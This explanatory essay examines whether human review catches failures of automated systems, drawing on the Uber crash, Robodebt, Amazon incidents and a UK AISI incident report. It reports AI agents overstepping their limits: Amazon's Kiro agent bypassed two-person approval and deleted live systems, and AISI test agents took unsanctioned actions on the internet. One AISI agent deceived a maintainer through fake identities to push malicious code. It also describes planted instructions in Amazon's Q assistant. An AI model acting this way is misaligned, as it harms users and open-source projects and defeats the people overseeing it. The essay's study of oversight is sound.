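Uber suspended its self-driving tests after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case fits well with Elish's argument that human operators get blamed for the failures of automated systems they only partly control, though Vasquez did fail to watch the road.

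### Human checks removed in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an organisation takes people out of the process. Welfare payments depended on what a recipient earned each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. Before the scheme, when the two didn't seem to match, staff usually investigated, for example by contacting the recipient's employer.

From 2015 the government dropped most of that work. Software spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, and recipients had to prove the resulting figures wrong. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then had no job for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while unemployed. The software would then calculate a debt for benefits the person had been entitled to.

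Some of the remaining staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme saw that its debts were false. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her department's leaders in 2017, but she had no power to change how the debts were calculated. Tribunal members also cancelled individual debts, but this helped only the people who had appealed. The government stopped relying on averaged income alone in November 2019, and a court set aside one woman's debt later that month. By then the scheme had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

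Of these cases, Robodebt comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, and it suggests that the old checks had prevented many false debts. It doesn't isolate the effect of human review, because the government also shifted the burden of proof and greatly increased the number of cases. A lawful method of calculating income would also have prevented the false debts, even without a reviewer.

### Amazon's coding assistant

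In July 2025 Amazon released a version of its Q coding assistant in which an outsider had inserted instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Unlike most vulnerabilities, these instructions were in plain English, so anyone who read them carefully would have seen the danger.

Amazon said the outsider had got the code into the project through an automated credential with too much access. Its explanation left out whether anybody had read the change before the release. Amazon also said that no customer's resources were affected and that a mistake in the inserted code had kept the instructions from running. That mistake prevented the damage, rather than Amazon's decision to withdraw the version and issue a clean one.

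A separate Amazon incident that December exposed a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues describe how the company's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's access, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems. The agent deleted and recreated part of the system, taking a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

### A maintainer who refused

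Human review worked in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 test runs in which agents powered by seven models attempted a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

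In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source program and used fake identities to pressure the program's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer could see the code, had the authority to reject the change, and had help from a stranger.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to improve his CV, Carrier Management (2026) reported. He had no duty to review the change, but he noticed that it was malicious and posted a warning. Two accounts, both belonging to the agent, replied that he was wrong. Demir thought he was arguing with people, and the replies made him doubt himself.

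Demir then ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude to help him evaluate it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Both checks confirmed his suspicion, and the maintainer agreed and rejected the change. Like the call workers in Pennsylvania, Demir could check without relying on the system's output.

Nobody knows whether the maintainer would have refused without the warning. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because of "human vigilance" rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. One refusal can't establish how often reviewers catch such code, and a project that didn't happen to get a student's warning might have accepted it.

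AISI's own oversight was less successful. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and the institute had no dedicated live monitoring of the tests. Its general security software eventually flagged unusual traffic, and staff shut down the runs within an hour of the alert. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the incident with recent ones at AI companies and said, "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored."

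The maintainer's refusal became public only because AISI discovered what its agent had done and published a report. Otherwise it would have looked like any other rejected change on a website that handles huge numbers of them. Even after the report, the OECD monitor's AI-written summary wrongly said that AISI had developed the AI, and it didn't mention the refusal.

### What principles the organisations had

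Most of these failures happened after somebody had published relevant principles.

| Case | Relevant principles |
| --- | --- |
| Choudhury's arrest, 2026 | Britain's police chiefs had endorsed a covenant on using AI in 2023 |
| Uber crash, 2018 | Uber's self-driving unit published its safety principles about eight months after the crash |
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | An Australian government advisory body had published 27 principles for automated decisions in 2004 |
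| Amazon's coding assistant, 2025 | Amazon had signed the White House commitments on AI in 2023 |
| AISI's tests, 2026 | AISI had its own guidelines on isolating agents during tests |

These cases show that having principles isn't enough to prevent a serious failure, but they can't show that principles are useless. If nearly every large organisation has principles, nearly every large failure will happen at one that has them. Counting reviewers has the same limitation.

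Organisations may write principles in response to a failure. A researcher who looked up Uber's principles in 2019 and its crash record from 2018 could therefore wrongly conclude that the principles had failed to prevent the crash.

A case can sometimes show where a principle stopped having an effect. Lawfulness was one of the values behind Australia's 2004 principles. Before Robodebt began, government lawyers warned that its method of averaging income might need new legislation, but the scheme went ahead without it. Officials needed someone with the power to make them follow the principle more than they needed a clearer one.

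AISI's guidelines recommend fitting an agent's restrictions to each test. The institute admits that it didn't reconsider the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable, but says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. If it used those controls because of the guidelines, the guidelines may have prevented similar incidents in those evaluations, and no database would record the prevented incidents.
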